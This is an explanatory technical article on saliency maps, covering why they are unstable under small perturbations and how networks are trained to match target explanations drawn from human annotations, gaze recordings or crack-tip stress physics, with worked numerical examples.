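# Training networks to match target explanations: where the target comes from, and what to use when no correct explanation is known

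## Saliency maps, why they are unstable, and where a training target can come from

A saliency map, often called an attribution, is a set of scores that indicates how much each input feature contributed to a machine-learning model's prediction. For an image classifier, the features are pixels, and the map is usually shown as a heat map over the image. For a text classifier, the features are words. Developers use saliency maps to find out whether a model relies on something it should ignore, and a doctor might use one to see which part of a scan led a model to classify it as malignant.

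Researchers at first computed saliency maps only after a network had finished training. Some now also use them during training. They compare the network's map with a target explanation, which is the map they want it to have, and adjust the network to bring the two closer. Choosing the target is difficult because a training photograph comes with a label such as "cat", which anyone can check, but not with a correct saliency map.

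### How to compute a map

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses a photograph of a dog and a cat. An image classifier gives the photograph a score for each of its classes, including "boxer" and "tiger cat". Each saliency map explains one score, so the photograph has one map for "boxer", which should highlight the dog, and another for "tiger cat".

The simplest map is the input gradient, the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) motivates it with the linear case. If the "tiger cat" score were a weighted sum of pixel values, the size of each weight would measure how much its pixel mattered. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any given image it behaves approximately like a linear function whose weights are the derivatives. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute values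 of these derivatives and, for colour images, kept the largest of the three channels at each pixel, so a bright pixel is one where a tiny change would move the score a lot. Computing the map takes one backward pass through the network.

Tiny changes can mislead, however. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, gave the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU is a standard network component that replaces negative numbers with zero. As x goes from 0 to 2, the output climbs from 0 to 1. But it levels off at x = 1, so at x = 2 the gradient is zero and x gets no credit for a change that it alone produced. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along the straight line from a baseline input x′ (for images, typically a black picture) to the actual input x:

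$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here F is the model's output and i is the feature. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the integral is 1/2. Multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives x a score of 1, which equals the change in the output. In general, the scores sum to the change in the output, F(x) − F(x′).

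Fixing the sum of the attributions doesn't determine how to divide it among the inputs. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, and the inputs go from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Integrated gradients assigns the whole change to the first input, while the Shapley-Shubik method, which comes from economics and obeys the same sum rule, splits it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues conceded that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective". They and others have proved that only integrated gradients satisfies certain lists of axioms, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each of these proofs assumes a particular class of methods and a particular path.

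Gradient maps also look noisy, with bright pixels scattered over parts of the image that seem irrelevant. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, proposed making n copies of the image, adding random noise to each, and averaging the n maps:

$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{1}^{n} M(x + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2))$$

They judged the results by eye and saw little improvement beyond about 50 copies.

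Grad-CAM, the method of Selvaraju and colleagues, uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels. This layer holds a stack of small grids, each recording where in the image some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to get its weight, adds up the weighted grids, and sets negative totals to zero. The resulting map is coarse (14 by 14 cells for two of the networks they used), but in a photograph of a cat and a dog, it highlights the cat for "tiger cat" and the dog for "boxer". Guided backpropagation, a variant of the input gradient, produced much sharper maps for the same photograph, but they were nearly identical for the two animals.

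### The same prediction with a different map

In one experiment in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018), a classifier labelled a photograph as a bull mastiff with probability 0.7308. After a change to the pixels that was mostly invisible to a person, the classifier gave the same label with probability 0.7307, but the input-gradient map looked completely different.

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for the perturbation that altered the map the most while changing each pixel only slightly and keeping the predicted label the same. In one picture of a truck, they moved the bright region of the map from the truck to a cloud above it, and the network still classified the picture correctly. Integrated gradients was the hardest of their three main methods to attack, but their perturbations changed its maps too.

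An attacker can even choose what the new map looks like. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, adjusted a photograph of a dog until its saliency map matched that of a cat photograph, while a second term in the objective kept the network's output nearly constant. They repeated this kind of attack on 100 images for each of six saliency methods. No classification changed, and the median shift in the output was around 0.001.

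The usual explanation is curvature, meaning how quickly the gradient changes as the input changes. Ghorbani and colleagues approximate the change in the gradient under a small perturbation δ as Hδ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of the score's second derivatives. In a linear model, H is zero and the gradient is the same everywhere, so no perturbation can change the map. Even a small perturbation can change it a lot if the model is strongly curved.

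For example, a toy model with a single ReLU can output the larger of its two input features as its score. At the input (1.01, 1.00), the score is 1.01 and the gradient is (1, 0), so the first feature gets all the credit. At (1.00, 1.01), the score is still 1.01, but the gradient is (0, 1), so all the credit goes to the second feature.

Dombrowski and colleagues describe the same thing geometrically. The inputs that share a given score form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to that surface. If the surface bends sharply, a small step along it turns the gradient sharply without changing the score. They proved that the direction of the gradient can change by at most the largest curvature times the distance travelled along the surface. This bound doesn't limit the change for ReLU networks, because the surface consists of flat pieces that meet at corners, as in the toy model, and the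 curvature at a corner is infinite. Replacing ReLU with softplus, a version with a rounded corner, makes the bound finite. It also helps explain why SmoothGrad makes a map more stable. In the toy model, averaging the gradient over noise much larger than the step between the two inputs gives roughly (0.5, 0.5) at both.

High dimension makes matters worse. Ghorbani and colleagues analysed a network with one layer of weights w followed by one nonlinearity, and found that a perturbation which nudges every pixel by ε in the worst direction changes the gradient in proportion to ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If the weight vector has length 1 and its d entries are equal in size, that sum is √d, or about 390 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. A nudge far too small to see at any one pixel adds up. (In so simple a network only the size of the gradient changes, and the ranking of the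 pixels survives. With several units, the balance between them can shift as well.)

*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) still starts from the curvature account, and notes that methods which explicitly control curvature make training about four times slower. It also reports that reducing curvature does not reliably stabilize maps made from the attention weights of transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. Attention weights are the proportions in which the network mixes information from different parts of the input, and how far a perturbation can shift these maps depends on how concentrated the attention can become.

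### Measuring how much a map has changed

Two measures are the most common in this literature. Top-k intersection is the share of the k highest-scoring features that remain in the top k after the perturbation. Kendall's rank correlation is the number of feature pairs that keep their order minus the number that switch, divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from 1 (same ranking) to −1 (reversed ranking).

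| Feature | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| E | 0.05 | 0.05 |

In this example, the top two features are A and B before the perturbation and C and A after it. Only A stays in the top two, so the top-2 intersection is 50 percent. The five features form ten pairs. Three pairs (A and C, B and C, B and D) swap order and seven do not, so the Kendall correlation is (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4.

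Papers define these measures differently, so their scores may not be directly comparable. *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) defines Kendall's correlation as the share of pairs that keep their order, which would be 0.7 here. *Explainability of Complex AI Models with Correlation Impact Ratio* (2026) measures top-k overlap by the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared features by the number that appear in either list. By that measure, the 50 percent overlap above becomes 33 percent.

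The two measures can also diverge on real images. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, attacked the map of a flower photograph and found a top-1000 intersection of 0.1 percent for an ordinary network, which is one pixel out of a thousand. Kendall's correlation was still 0.26. On the usual definition that means some 63 percent of all pixel pairs had kept their order, even though the brightest pixels were almost all new. (Networks that Chen and colleagues trained against such attacks did far better on the same image, at about 60 percent and 0.7.)

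Neither measure takes account of where the pixels are. A bright pixel that moves one place to the left counts as a complete loss, though a viewer would hardly notice. Ghorbani and colleagues found that random noise of 8 intensity units per pixel pushed the average top-1000 intersection below 30 percent on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, but left the overall shape of the maps largely intact. Their deliberate attacks moved the whole bright region, which is better evidence that a person would draw a different conclusion from the map.

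### Robust, plausible and faithful

Attribution robustness is how little a saliency map changes under a small perturbation that does not change the prediction. Prediction robustness is how well a model keeps its correct prediction under small perturbations. The bull mastiff example shows that the map can change even when the prediction stays the same.

Chen and colleagues explain why training for prediction robustness gives only weak control over the saliency map. The standard method, adversarial training, changes each training input within a small bound to raise the model's loss (its measure of error) as much as possible, then trains on the changed input. This limits the total change in the loss, which equals the sum of the integrated-gradients scores for that change. Scores of +5 and −5 on two pixels cancel, so the total can be small even when the individual scores are large.

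Saliency maps can also be judged on plausibility and faithfulness, whether or not they are stable. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its decision. A plausible saliency map highlights what a person would point to, and a faithful one highlights what the model relies on.

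Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system than without it, because they could trust the answer when the highlights looked sensible, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model works. A map can also look wrong to a person but correctly show what the model uses. Sundararajan and colleagues show a photograph of a cabbage butterfly for which integrated gradients highlights the leaf as well as the butterfly. A person asked to mark the butterfly would leave the leaf out, but if the network uses the leaf as a clue, the map should include it.

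Networks with robust predictions tend to have more plausible saliency maps. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) finds that their input gradients look much more like the object in the picture than those of ordinary networks. Neither this resemblance nor stability establishes that a map is faithful to the network. A procedure that returned the same heat map for every image would have perfect attribution robustness without explaining any of the network's predictions.

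Researchers disagree more about whether a faithful map can be unstable. Ghorbani and colleagues say it can, because the input gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both the original and the perturbed image, so the fragility belongs to the network. Jacovi and Goldberg report that the field commonly assumes a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Explainability*, list insensitivity to small perturbations among the requirements for any explanation method. Ghorbani and colleagues seem right that the gradient is a correct measurement, but most people who look at a heat map want the reason for the prediction, and a reason that changes completely between two indistinguishable pictures is of little use to them.

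### Where a target can come from

A supplied target comes from outside the model, such as a person's outline of the object in an image or highlighting of the words that matter in a sentence. A clean-input target is the model's own map for the unperturbed input, and training pushes the maps for perturbed copies of that input to match it. Researchers use a substitute target when they have no annotations. It comes from another model, such as one with more robust predictions, or from a computation on the data.

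Each source depends on a different assumption about what a correct explanation is. With a supplied target, the assumption is that the correct map is the one a person would draw. Jacovi and Goldberg would call this a standard of plausibility, and they doubt that people can supply any other kind, because someone who already knew how the model reached its decision would not need an explanation. With a clean-input target, the assumption is that the map is correct before the input is disturbed. With a substitute target, the assumption is that the other model, or the pattern in the data, already picks out the features that ought to count.

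## How a network is trained to match a target explanation

The training procedure is much the same whichever kind of target a developer chooses. Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the prediction loss, which measures how far the predictions are from the correct labels. Training on explanations adds an explanation loss, which measures how far the network's saliency map is from the target. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, give the general objective, which in slightly simplified notation is

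$$\min_\theta \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \lambda \, d\big(\xi(f_\theta, x, y),\, E\big)$$

Here f is the network, θ its weights, x the input and y the label. The saliency method is ξ, the target explanation is E, and d is the distance between the map and the target. The number λ sets how much the explanation loss counts, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training. (With a clean-input target, each step also includes a search for the perturbation that moves the map the most.)

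### One training step

With the input gradient as the saliency map, a training step goes as follows:

1. The forward pass runs the input through the network and produces a score for each class. The scores and the label give the prediction loss.
2. A backward pass differentiates one of the scores with respect to the input. The result is the saliency map.
3. The distance d compares the map with the target and gives a single number, the explanation loss.
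4. A second differentiation finds how the total loss changes with each weight, and training moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it.

The fourth step is unusual because it differentiates the map, which is already a derivative. Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, traces this technique to a 1992 paper by Drucker and Le Cun, who penalised the size of the gradient on every feature without using a target explanation.

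To see how an explanation loss changes the weights, suppose a small network's score is v · ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), with v = 1, w₁ = 0.6 and w₂ = 0.4. When the ReLU is on, the input gradient is (vw₁, vw₂), or (0.6, 0.4). An annotator has marked the second feature as irrelevant, so the explanation loss is the square of that feature's gradient, (vw₂)² = 0.16. The derivative of this loss is 0.8 with respect to w₂, 0.32 with respect to v, and zero with respect to w₁. Ignoring the prediction loss, a gradient descent step of size 0.1 lowers w₂ to 0.32 and v to 0.968. The input gradient is then about (0.58, 0.31), and the explanation loss falls to about 0.096. Because v scales both gradients, the gradient on the first feature also falls, even though the annotator didn't mark that feature as irrelevant.

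This works for ReLU networks even though they are piecewise linear, which makes their input gradient constant around almost every input. Etmann explains that training changes the weights, and the input gradient still varies with them. In the small network, the map (vw₁, vw₂) contains v and both w's, although it doesn't contain x. The map jumps when a change in the weights switches a ReLU on or off, but Etmann argues that averaging the loss over a batch of inputs smooths these jumps enough for training to work.

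He also shows that if the map is the gradient of a raw class score in a ReLU network, the explanation loss has zero derivative with respect to every bias (the constant added before each ReLU), so it directly trains only the weights.

### Time and memory

Etmann treats the forward and backward passes as one network of twice the depth, so double backpropagation is ordinary backpropagation through that longer network. Most of the computing time goes to applying layers' weights, forwards or backwards, so he counts those operations. For a network with L layers, ordinary training needs 2L − 1 of them, and training with a gradient penalty generally needs 5L − 2. With 50 layers, the count rises from 99 to 248. If the penalty applies to the gradient of the prediction loss, training needs only 4L − 1 operations, or 199, because the two calculations share results. The count is also 4L − 1 for the gradient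 of a raw class score in a ReLU network. The explanation loss therefore makes a training step take roughly two to two and a half times as long.

Memory use also grows, because the second differentiation needs intermediate results from both passes. *OMP* (2025) trains on a network's derivatives for a different purpose and computes them in a forward pass. It derives that this doubles the memory needed for each layer. When memory is the limit, the developer has to halve the batch size or make a similar compromise.

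Integrated gradients cost much more, because the method needs the gradient at many points between the baseline and the input, and training then has to differentiate through all of them. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, note that the usual recommendation is 20 to 300 gradient calculations per map, and that earlier researchers had found training to take up to 30 times as long as usual. Their alternative, expected gradients, replaces the single baseline with an average over the training data D:

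$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\; \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

During training, they draw one random baseline x′ and one random point α on the path, which takes a single extra gradient calculation per step. One draw gives a poor map of any particular image, but Erion and colleagues found it sufficient because the errors average out over many training steps. (If the explanation loss squares the scores, they don't cancel entirely. The average of a square is larger than the square of the average, so training also penalises variation between draws.)

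More draws quickly increase the memory and computation needed. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) measured this on ResNet-50, a common image classifier, trained on ImageNet. Expected gradients with 32 baselines used 14.57 GB of memory, compared with 4.21 GB for the paper's own method, X-Gradient, and about 130 times as much computation as X-Gradient. X-Gradient needs less of both because it works with a special class of networks, for which a single backward pass gives the exact integrated gradients.

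Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, used these special networks for the same reason. They also reduced computation in two other ways. When a photograph contained several kinds of object, they computed the map for only one of them, chosen at random, at each training step. They also tried matching maps at a layer halfway through the network, which avoids a full backward pass to the pixels. Training then ran 1.7 times faster, and the pixel-level maps improved about as much as when they were matched directly.

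### Choosing the distance

Suppose a model has two input features, its map is (0.6, 0.4), and the target is (1, 0), which means only the first feature should count. The squared error is the sum of the squared differences, 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. The cosine loss is one minus the cosine of the angle between the map and the target. The cosine is 0.6 divided by the length of the map, √0.52, so the loss is about 0.168.

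Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, introduced a penalty that looks only at features marked as irrelevant. For one training example x with correct class y, the loss is

$$-\log p_y(x) + \lambda \sum_i a_i\, g_i^2, \qquad g_i = \frac{\partial}{\partial x_i} \sum_c \log p_c(x)$$

The first term is cross-entropy, the usual prediction loss for a classifier, where p_c(x) is the predicted probability of class c. In the second term, aᵢ is 1 if feature i is irrelevant for this example and 0 otherwise, so the term penalizes only gradients on irrelevant features. The full objective sums these terms over all training examples and adds a standard penalty on large weights. If we treat the map in the two-feature example as the gradient, the gradient penalty is 0.4² = 0.16.

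Ross and colleagues did not reward large gradients on the relevant features, because nobody knows in advance how large those gradients ought to be. If an input is far from the boundary between two classes, a small change to it shouldn't alter the prediction much, so even a relevant feature should have a small gradient there. Ross and colleagues also differentiated the logarithm of the probabilities, because this worked best in practice. The gradient of the logarithm is more even than the gradient of the probability, which is large mainly near the boundary.

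The drawback appears if every score in the map is divided by ten:

| Explanation loss | Map (0.6, 0.4) | Map (0.06, 0.04) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.32 | 0.885 |
| Cosine loss | 0.168 | 0.168 |
| Penalty on feature 2 | 0.16 | 0.0016 |

The second feature still holds 40 percent of the attribution, and the cosine loss is unchanged because it depends only on proportions. But the penalty has fallen by a factor of 100. A network can therefore satisfy an unnormalised penalty by shrinking all its gradients, without changing which features it relies on. The squared error has the opposite problem, since it has risen only because the first feature's gradient is now further from the arbitrary target of 1.

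Shrinking the gradients can raise the classification loss. Take a linear classifier with two classes, whose score is 0.6x₁ + 0.4x₂, and the input (4, 4). The score is 4, which gives the correct class a probability of 98 percent and a cross-entropy of 0.018. Dividing both weights by ten cuts the probability to 60 percent and raises the cross-entropy to 0.513. For this input, the change lowers the total loss only if λ is above about 3. If the first feature is enough to classify the data, weights of (1, 0) are better still, because they keep the score at 4 and bring the penalty to zero. Shrinking both weights becomes attractive when λ is large and the irrelevant second feature is hard to replace. A deep network can also keep its predictions confident while making its gradients tiny, by staying nearly flat around the training inputs and changing steeply between them.

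In experiments by Ross and colleagues, the penalty changed which features a network used, as well as shrinking its gradients. They added a grey square to a corner of each image in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The square's shade depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network got 99.6 percent right in training but only 55 percent in the test. When the squares were marked as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96 percent, the same network's level on normal MNIST, which is only possible if it had learned to read the digits. However, these were small networks, and the researchers knew exactly which pixels to mark because they had added the misleading feature themselves.

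Normalising the map before comparing it removes the incentive to shrink. Rao and colleagues divide each map by its largest value, which turns both (0.6, 0.4) and (0.06, 0.04) into (1, 0.67). They describe the 2017 penalty as if it did this too, but the original formula has no such division. They compared a normalised version of it with three other losses, all of which use a mask that is 1 where the object is and 0 elsewhere. For the two-feature example, the losses are:

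| Loss | What it measures | Value | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised 2017 penalty | Sum of squared scores outside the mask | 0.44 | 0 |
| L1 | Average gap between map and mask | 0.33 | 0 |
| Per-pixel cross-entropy | Average of −log(score) inside the mask | 0 | 0 |
| Energy | Minus the share of positive attribution inside the mask | −0.6 | −1 |

Per-pixel cross-entropy is already at its minimum, because the first feature has the highest score and the loss does not depend on the second. This loss had only a minor effect on the maps that Rao and colleagues show. The L1 loss is lowest when the map fills the whole mask evenly, even if the mask is a rectangle that includes some background. The Energy loss lets the network concentrate on any part of the masked region.

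On two large photograph collections, the Energy loss gave the best trade-off between classification quality and the share of attribution inside the mask. The L1 loss did best on the overlap between the mask and the brightest part of the map. Each loss did best on the measure most similar to it, so these results alone don't show which is better. Rao and colleagues favour the Energy loss partly because it also worked better with inaccurate masks.

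Researchers have normalised in other ways. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) normalises both the integrated gradients and the target for text classifiers, then uses the squared error. *Attention Grounded Enhancement for Visual Document Retrieval* (2025) works with attention maps rather than gradients, and found that a cosine loss beat both a loss that matches the full distribution of attention and one that contrasts the most important regions with the rest. According to the paper, the cosine did better because it depends mostly on the high-scoring regions and is barely affected by small differences elsewhere, which helps when the target is noisy. The cosine is undefined for a map of zeros. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018) added 10⁻⁶ to the denominator of a squared cosine to keep the calculation stable.

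### Choosing λ

Developers usually choose a setting like λ by trying several values and keeping the one with the best accuracy on validation data, which they hold back from training. This can fail when the validation images contain the same grey squares as the training images. A network that relies on the squares will then score higher than one that uses the digits, and the best λ will appear to be zero.

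Ross recommends raising λ until the prediction loss and the explanation loss are about equal in size. In his tests, accuracy on data without the misleading pattern was also highest in this range, and being off by a factor of ten made little difference. Most of the 2017 experiments used λ = 1000 under this rule, but that value doesn't carry over to other settings. For example, rescaling pixel values from 0–255 to 0–1 makes each gradient 255 times larger and a squared, unnormalised penalty about 65,000 times larger.

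If λ is too small, the network still relies fully or partly on the features it should ignore. Ross and colleagues built small images that a network could classify by either of two rules, one based on the corners and one on the top row. Without a penalty, networks always learned the corner rule. As the researchers penalised use of the corners more strongly, the networks switched to the top-row rule, but across a wide range of λ they used a mixture of the two.

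If λ is too large, the prediction loss hardly matters. A network that gives the same output for every input has zero gradients and so incurs no penalty, and Ross found that accuracy fell to the level of random guessing. A large λ is also harmful if the target is unreliable. In *Attention Grounded Enhancement for Visual Document Retrieval*, the target came from another model's attention, and the best λ was 0.1. According to the paper, a stronger term risks fitting the noise in that attention, while a weaker one leaves useful detail unused.

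Between these extremes, the choice depends on how much accuracy the developer will give up. Erion and colleagues looked for the λ that reduced their explanation loss the most while keeping accuracy within 10 percent of the ordinary network's. (Their loss had no target and encouraged neighbouring pixels to have similar scores.) On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.85, but accuracy on noisy images was much better. With a limit of 1 percent, they still found a modest gain. Rao and colleagues instead trained with three values of λ and kept every model that no other model beat on all their measures at once.

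Dembinsky and colleagues chose the λ with the highest accuracy on images in which the misleading pattern was random. This avoids the validation problem, but it requires such images, and a developer with plenty of them could train on them directly. The researchers also report accuracy on the same images they used to choose λ, which probably makes the gains look slightly larger than they are.

λ doesn't have to stay the same throughout training. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Attribution to Action*, leave the explanation loss out at first, so that the classifier can learn to make reasonable predictions before an unstable target starts to influence it.

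### Why the saliency method matters

The explanation loss only controls what the chosen saliency method can detect. At x = 2, the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) from the previous section has a gradient of zero, although x produced the whole output. If an annotator marks x as irrelevant, a penalty on the squared gradient is zero there, so training doesn't reduce the model's dependence on x. Integrated gradients give x a score of 1, so a penalty on their square is 1, and training will reduce that dependence.

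Erion and colleagues tested on synthetic data how well each method finds the features that matter to a model. In one test of whether a method finds the features that raise the output, integrated gradients scored 3.67, input gradients 0.10 and a random ranking 0.03. Input gradients did much better when the test counted only the size of the attribution, ignoring its sign. They scored 0.84, against 0.91 for integrated gradients and 0.59 for a random ranking. An input gradient gives the effect of slightly increasing a feature, not whether the feature's present value raised the output.

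Erion and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to have smooth expected-gradients maps, and it was more than twice as accurate on very noisy images as the ordinary network. Smoothing the input gradients instead, with λ chosen in the same way, did not produce this improvement.

Other evidence favors plain input gradients. Ying and colleagues compared several methods and found that plain gradients worked best, though only by a modest margin, so Dembinsky and colleagues used them for training. Ying and colleagues were matching saliency maps to human annotations, whereas Erion and colleagues were smoothing the maps, so the better method may depend on the explanation loss. A good match under one saliency method also doesn't guarantee a good match under another.

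The type of network also affects the results. Rao and colleagues tested B-cos networks, whose class scores are exact sums of contributions from the pixels. After training with the Energy loss on pixel-level maps, these networks placed 71.7 percent of their positive attribution inside the object's box, with an F1 score (a measure of classification quality) of 79.4 percent. The best ordinary networks reached 55.8 percent, with an F1 score of 69.0 percent. The B-cos networks were already ahead before this training, but they also improved the most. When the researchers instead matched the coarser maps at the final layer, every type of network improved.

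## Targets supplied by people or by known physics

To use a supplied target in an explanation loss, the developer first has to convert a person's marks, or a quantity calculated from physics, into one number per feature. The meaning of each number depends on the annotation. For example, a box around a dog shows where the evidence for "dog" should be, whereas a mark over the hospital's tag on a chest X-ray shows only that the tag should not be used as evidence.

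| Annotation | Number for each feature | Usual effect of the explanation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Box or outline around an object | 1 inside, 0 outside | Moves attribution inside |
| Highlighted words | 1 if highlighted, 0 otherwise | Makes highlighted words count in favour of the label |
| Regions drawn by several people | Average of their drawings, from 0 to 1 | Makes the map resemble the average drawing |
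| Mark on a feature to ignore | 1 if irrelevant, 0 otherwise | Shrinks the gradient on that feature |
| Physical field | Calculated intensity, as 0 or 1 or on a scale between them | Makes the map resemble the field |

### Boxes and highlighted words

Rao and colleagues used boxes because they take much less work to draw than exact outlines. For each class in a photograph, they set the mask to 1 inside the boxes around all objects of that class and to 0 elsewhere. A picture of a cyclist has one mask for "bicycle" and another for "person". The separate masks matter because a network trained on many such pictures can learn to treat a person as evidence for a bicycle.

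A box nearly always contains some background as well as the object, and the Energy loss doesn't constrain which part of the box the network uses. Rao and colleagues checked this using exact object outlines, which were available for some test images. Networks trained with the Energy loss placed a larger share of the attribution within the box on the object than networks trained with the L1 loss did.

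For text, Ghaeini, Fern and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency Learning*, used highlighted words. A language network represents each word as a list of d numbers, called an embedding, so one word has d derivatives. They add these up and penalise a highlighted word only if the sum is negative:

$$\lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\Big(0,\; -Z_i \sum_{j=1}^{d} \frac{\partial f}{\partial X_{i,j}}\Big)$$

Here Zᵢ is 1 if word i is highlighted and 0 otherwise, and Xᵢ,ⱼ is the j-th number in that word's embedding. In a sentence about an attack on Iraq, for example, "attack" is highlighted because the task is to detect whether the sentence reports an event. If the derivatives for "attack" are 0.3, −0.5 and 0.1, they sum to −0.1 and the penalty is 0.1. Any positive sum makes the penalty zero, even if the network relies far more on other words.

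The requirement is deliberately weak because, as Ghaeini and colleagues argue, people can easily point to words that support a label but can seldom declare a word completely irrelevant. A sentence without highlights has zeros everywhere and adds nothing to the explanation loss, so a developer can mix annotated and unannotated text.

The highlights in this study were simulated because none from people were available. In two event-detection datasets, the highlighted words were those that existing annotations listed as triggers of the event. In two fill-in-the-blank datasets, where the network decides whether a sentence contains the missing word, the missing word was highlighted. On one of the event datasets, the share of highlighted words with a positive gradient rose from 62 to 99 percent, and accuracy rose from 74.4 to 76.9 percent. Accuracy on the other three datasets rose by between 0.4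 and 1.0 points. These highlights are unusually informative, since in the fill-in-the-blank task they mark the answer. Highlights from real annotators would probably be less precise.

### Drawings and eye movements

In *Training Better Deep Learning Models Using Human Saliency*, Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2024) took their targets from people doing the same task as the network. In one of their three tasks, the network had to tell real faces from synthetic ones. For this task, 363 people recruited online saw pairs of faces, judged which was real, and drew on the regions that supported their decision. Boyd and colleagues kept only the drawings from correct judgements and averaged them for each image, so a pixel marked in three out of four of these drawings has a target of 0.75.

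Their second task was to detect attempts to fool an iris scanner. The annotators were students and staff at the University of Notre Dame with no training in iris recognition. For the third task, finding abnormalities in chest X-rays, the researchers used recordings of radiologists' eye movements. They placed a blurred spot wherever a radiologist's gaze had rested for at least 150 milliseconds and gave longer fixations more weight. Recording gaze takes no extra effort from the radiologists, who were dictating their usual reports. But gaze is less direct evidence than a drawing, because a radiologist may study a region for a long time and conclude that it is normal.

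Their method, called CYBORG, compares these targets with a coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer, much like a Grad-CAM map. The objective is α times the classification loss plus (1 − α) times the distance between the two maps. They trained each network ten times and measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that the network ranks a random fake or abnormal image above a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5. The results for DenseNet-121, one of three networks they tried, were:

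| Task | Training images | Ordinary training | CYBORG, one setting for all tasks | CYBORG, tuned for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic faces | 1,821 | 0.528 | 0.619 | 0.714 |
| Irises | 765 | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.929 |
| Chest X-rays | 1,988 | 0.734 | 0.756 | 0.762 |

The middle CYBORG column is the fairer comparison. For the last column, they searched through about 20 values of α and five distance measures on each task. (Masks from segmentation networks, which need no annotators, gave part of the benefit.)

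The gain was largest for faces, where the test included image generators that were absent from the training data. Ordinary training did not match CYBORG on faces even with ten times as many images from the original sources. It did match CYBORG on the other two tasks, with 2.4 times as many iris images and 6.1 times as many X-rays. For irises, that is only about 1,800 images, and the researchers had more than 23,000 labelled iris images in their validation set. A developer with that many would do better to train on some of them than to pay for drawings. Drawings are more valuable when the developer cannot collect the relevant data, such as fakes from a generator that does not exist yet.

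CYBORG supervises the map for one class per image. *Divisive Decisions* (2025) supervises the maps for both classes in a two-class problem, on the idea that they should differ where people marked something important. Supervising the second map helped on one task but not on others.

### Stress around a crack tip

In some scientific problems, a known formula describes where the evidence should be. In *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations*, Talies, Breitbarth and Melching (2025) trained a network to find the tip of a growing crack in an aluminium sheet. The network takes as input how far each point on the surface has moved under load, and marks the pixels where the tip probably is. Earlier work had found that an ordinary network of this kind relied mainly on the path of the crack behind the tip, where the measurements often contain artifacts.

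Williams showed that the stress around the tip of an open crack follows a series of known terms with unknown coefficients. Talies and colleagues fitted the coefficients to the measured displacements and computed the von Mises stress, which combines the stress components at each point into one number. They made two targets from this stress. The binary target is 1 where the stress exceeds a threshold and 0 elsewhere. The gradual target cuts off the low values and rescales the rest from 0 to 1.

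For comparison, they also made two deliberately misleading targets, which directed the attribution to one or two corners of the image. They trained ten networks with each target and ten with none. Each network with a target trained for 30 epochs (passes through the training data) without using it and for 370 epochs using it, with a cosine loss and λ = 2. In preliminary tests, a larger λ often ruined the predictions within a few epochs, and the networks rarely recovered.

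| Target | Validation loss (lower is better) | Reliability on the most unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| Binary stress | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Gradual stress | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Misleading, one corner | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Misleading, two corners | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| None | 0.72 | 0.86 |

Both stress targets improved the validation loss, but on the data that differed most from the training set, the binary target gave the best result and the gradual target the worst, with very large differences between the gradual target's ten networks. Talies and colleagues conclude that physically guided models are more robust, but this evidence supports that conclusion only for the binary target.

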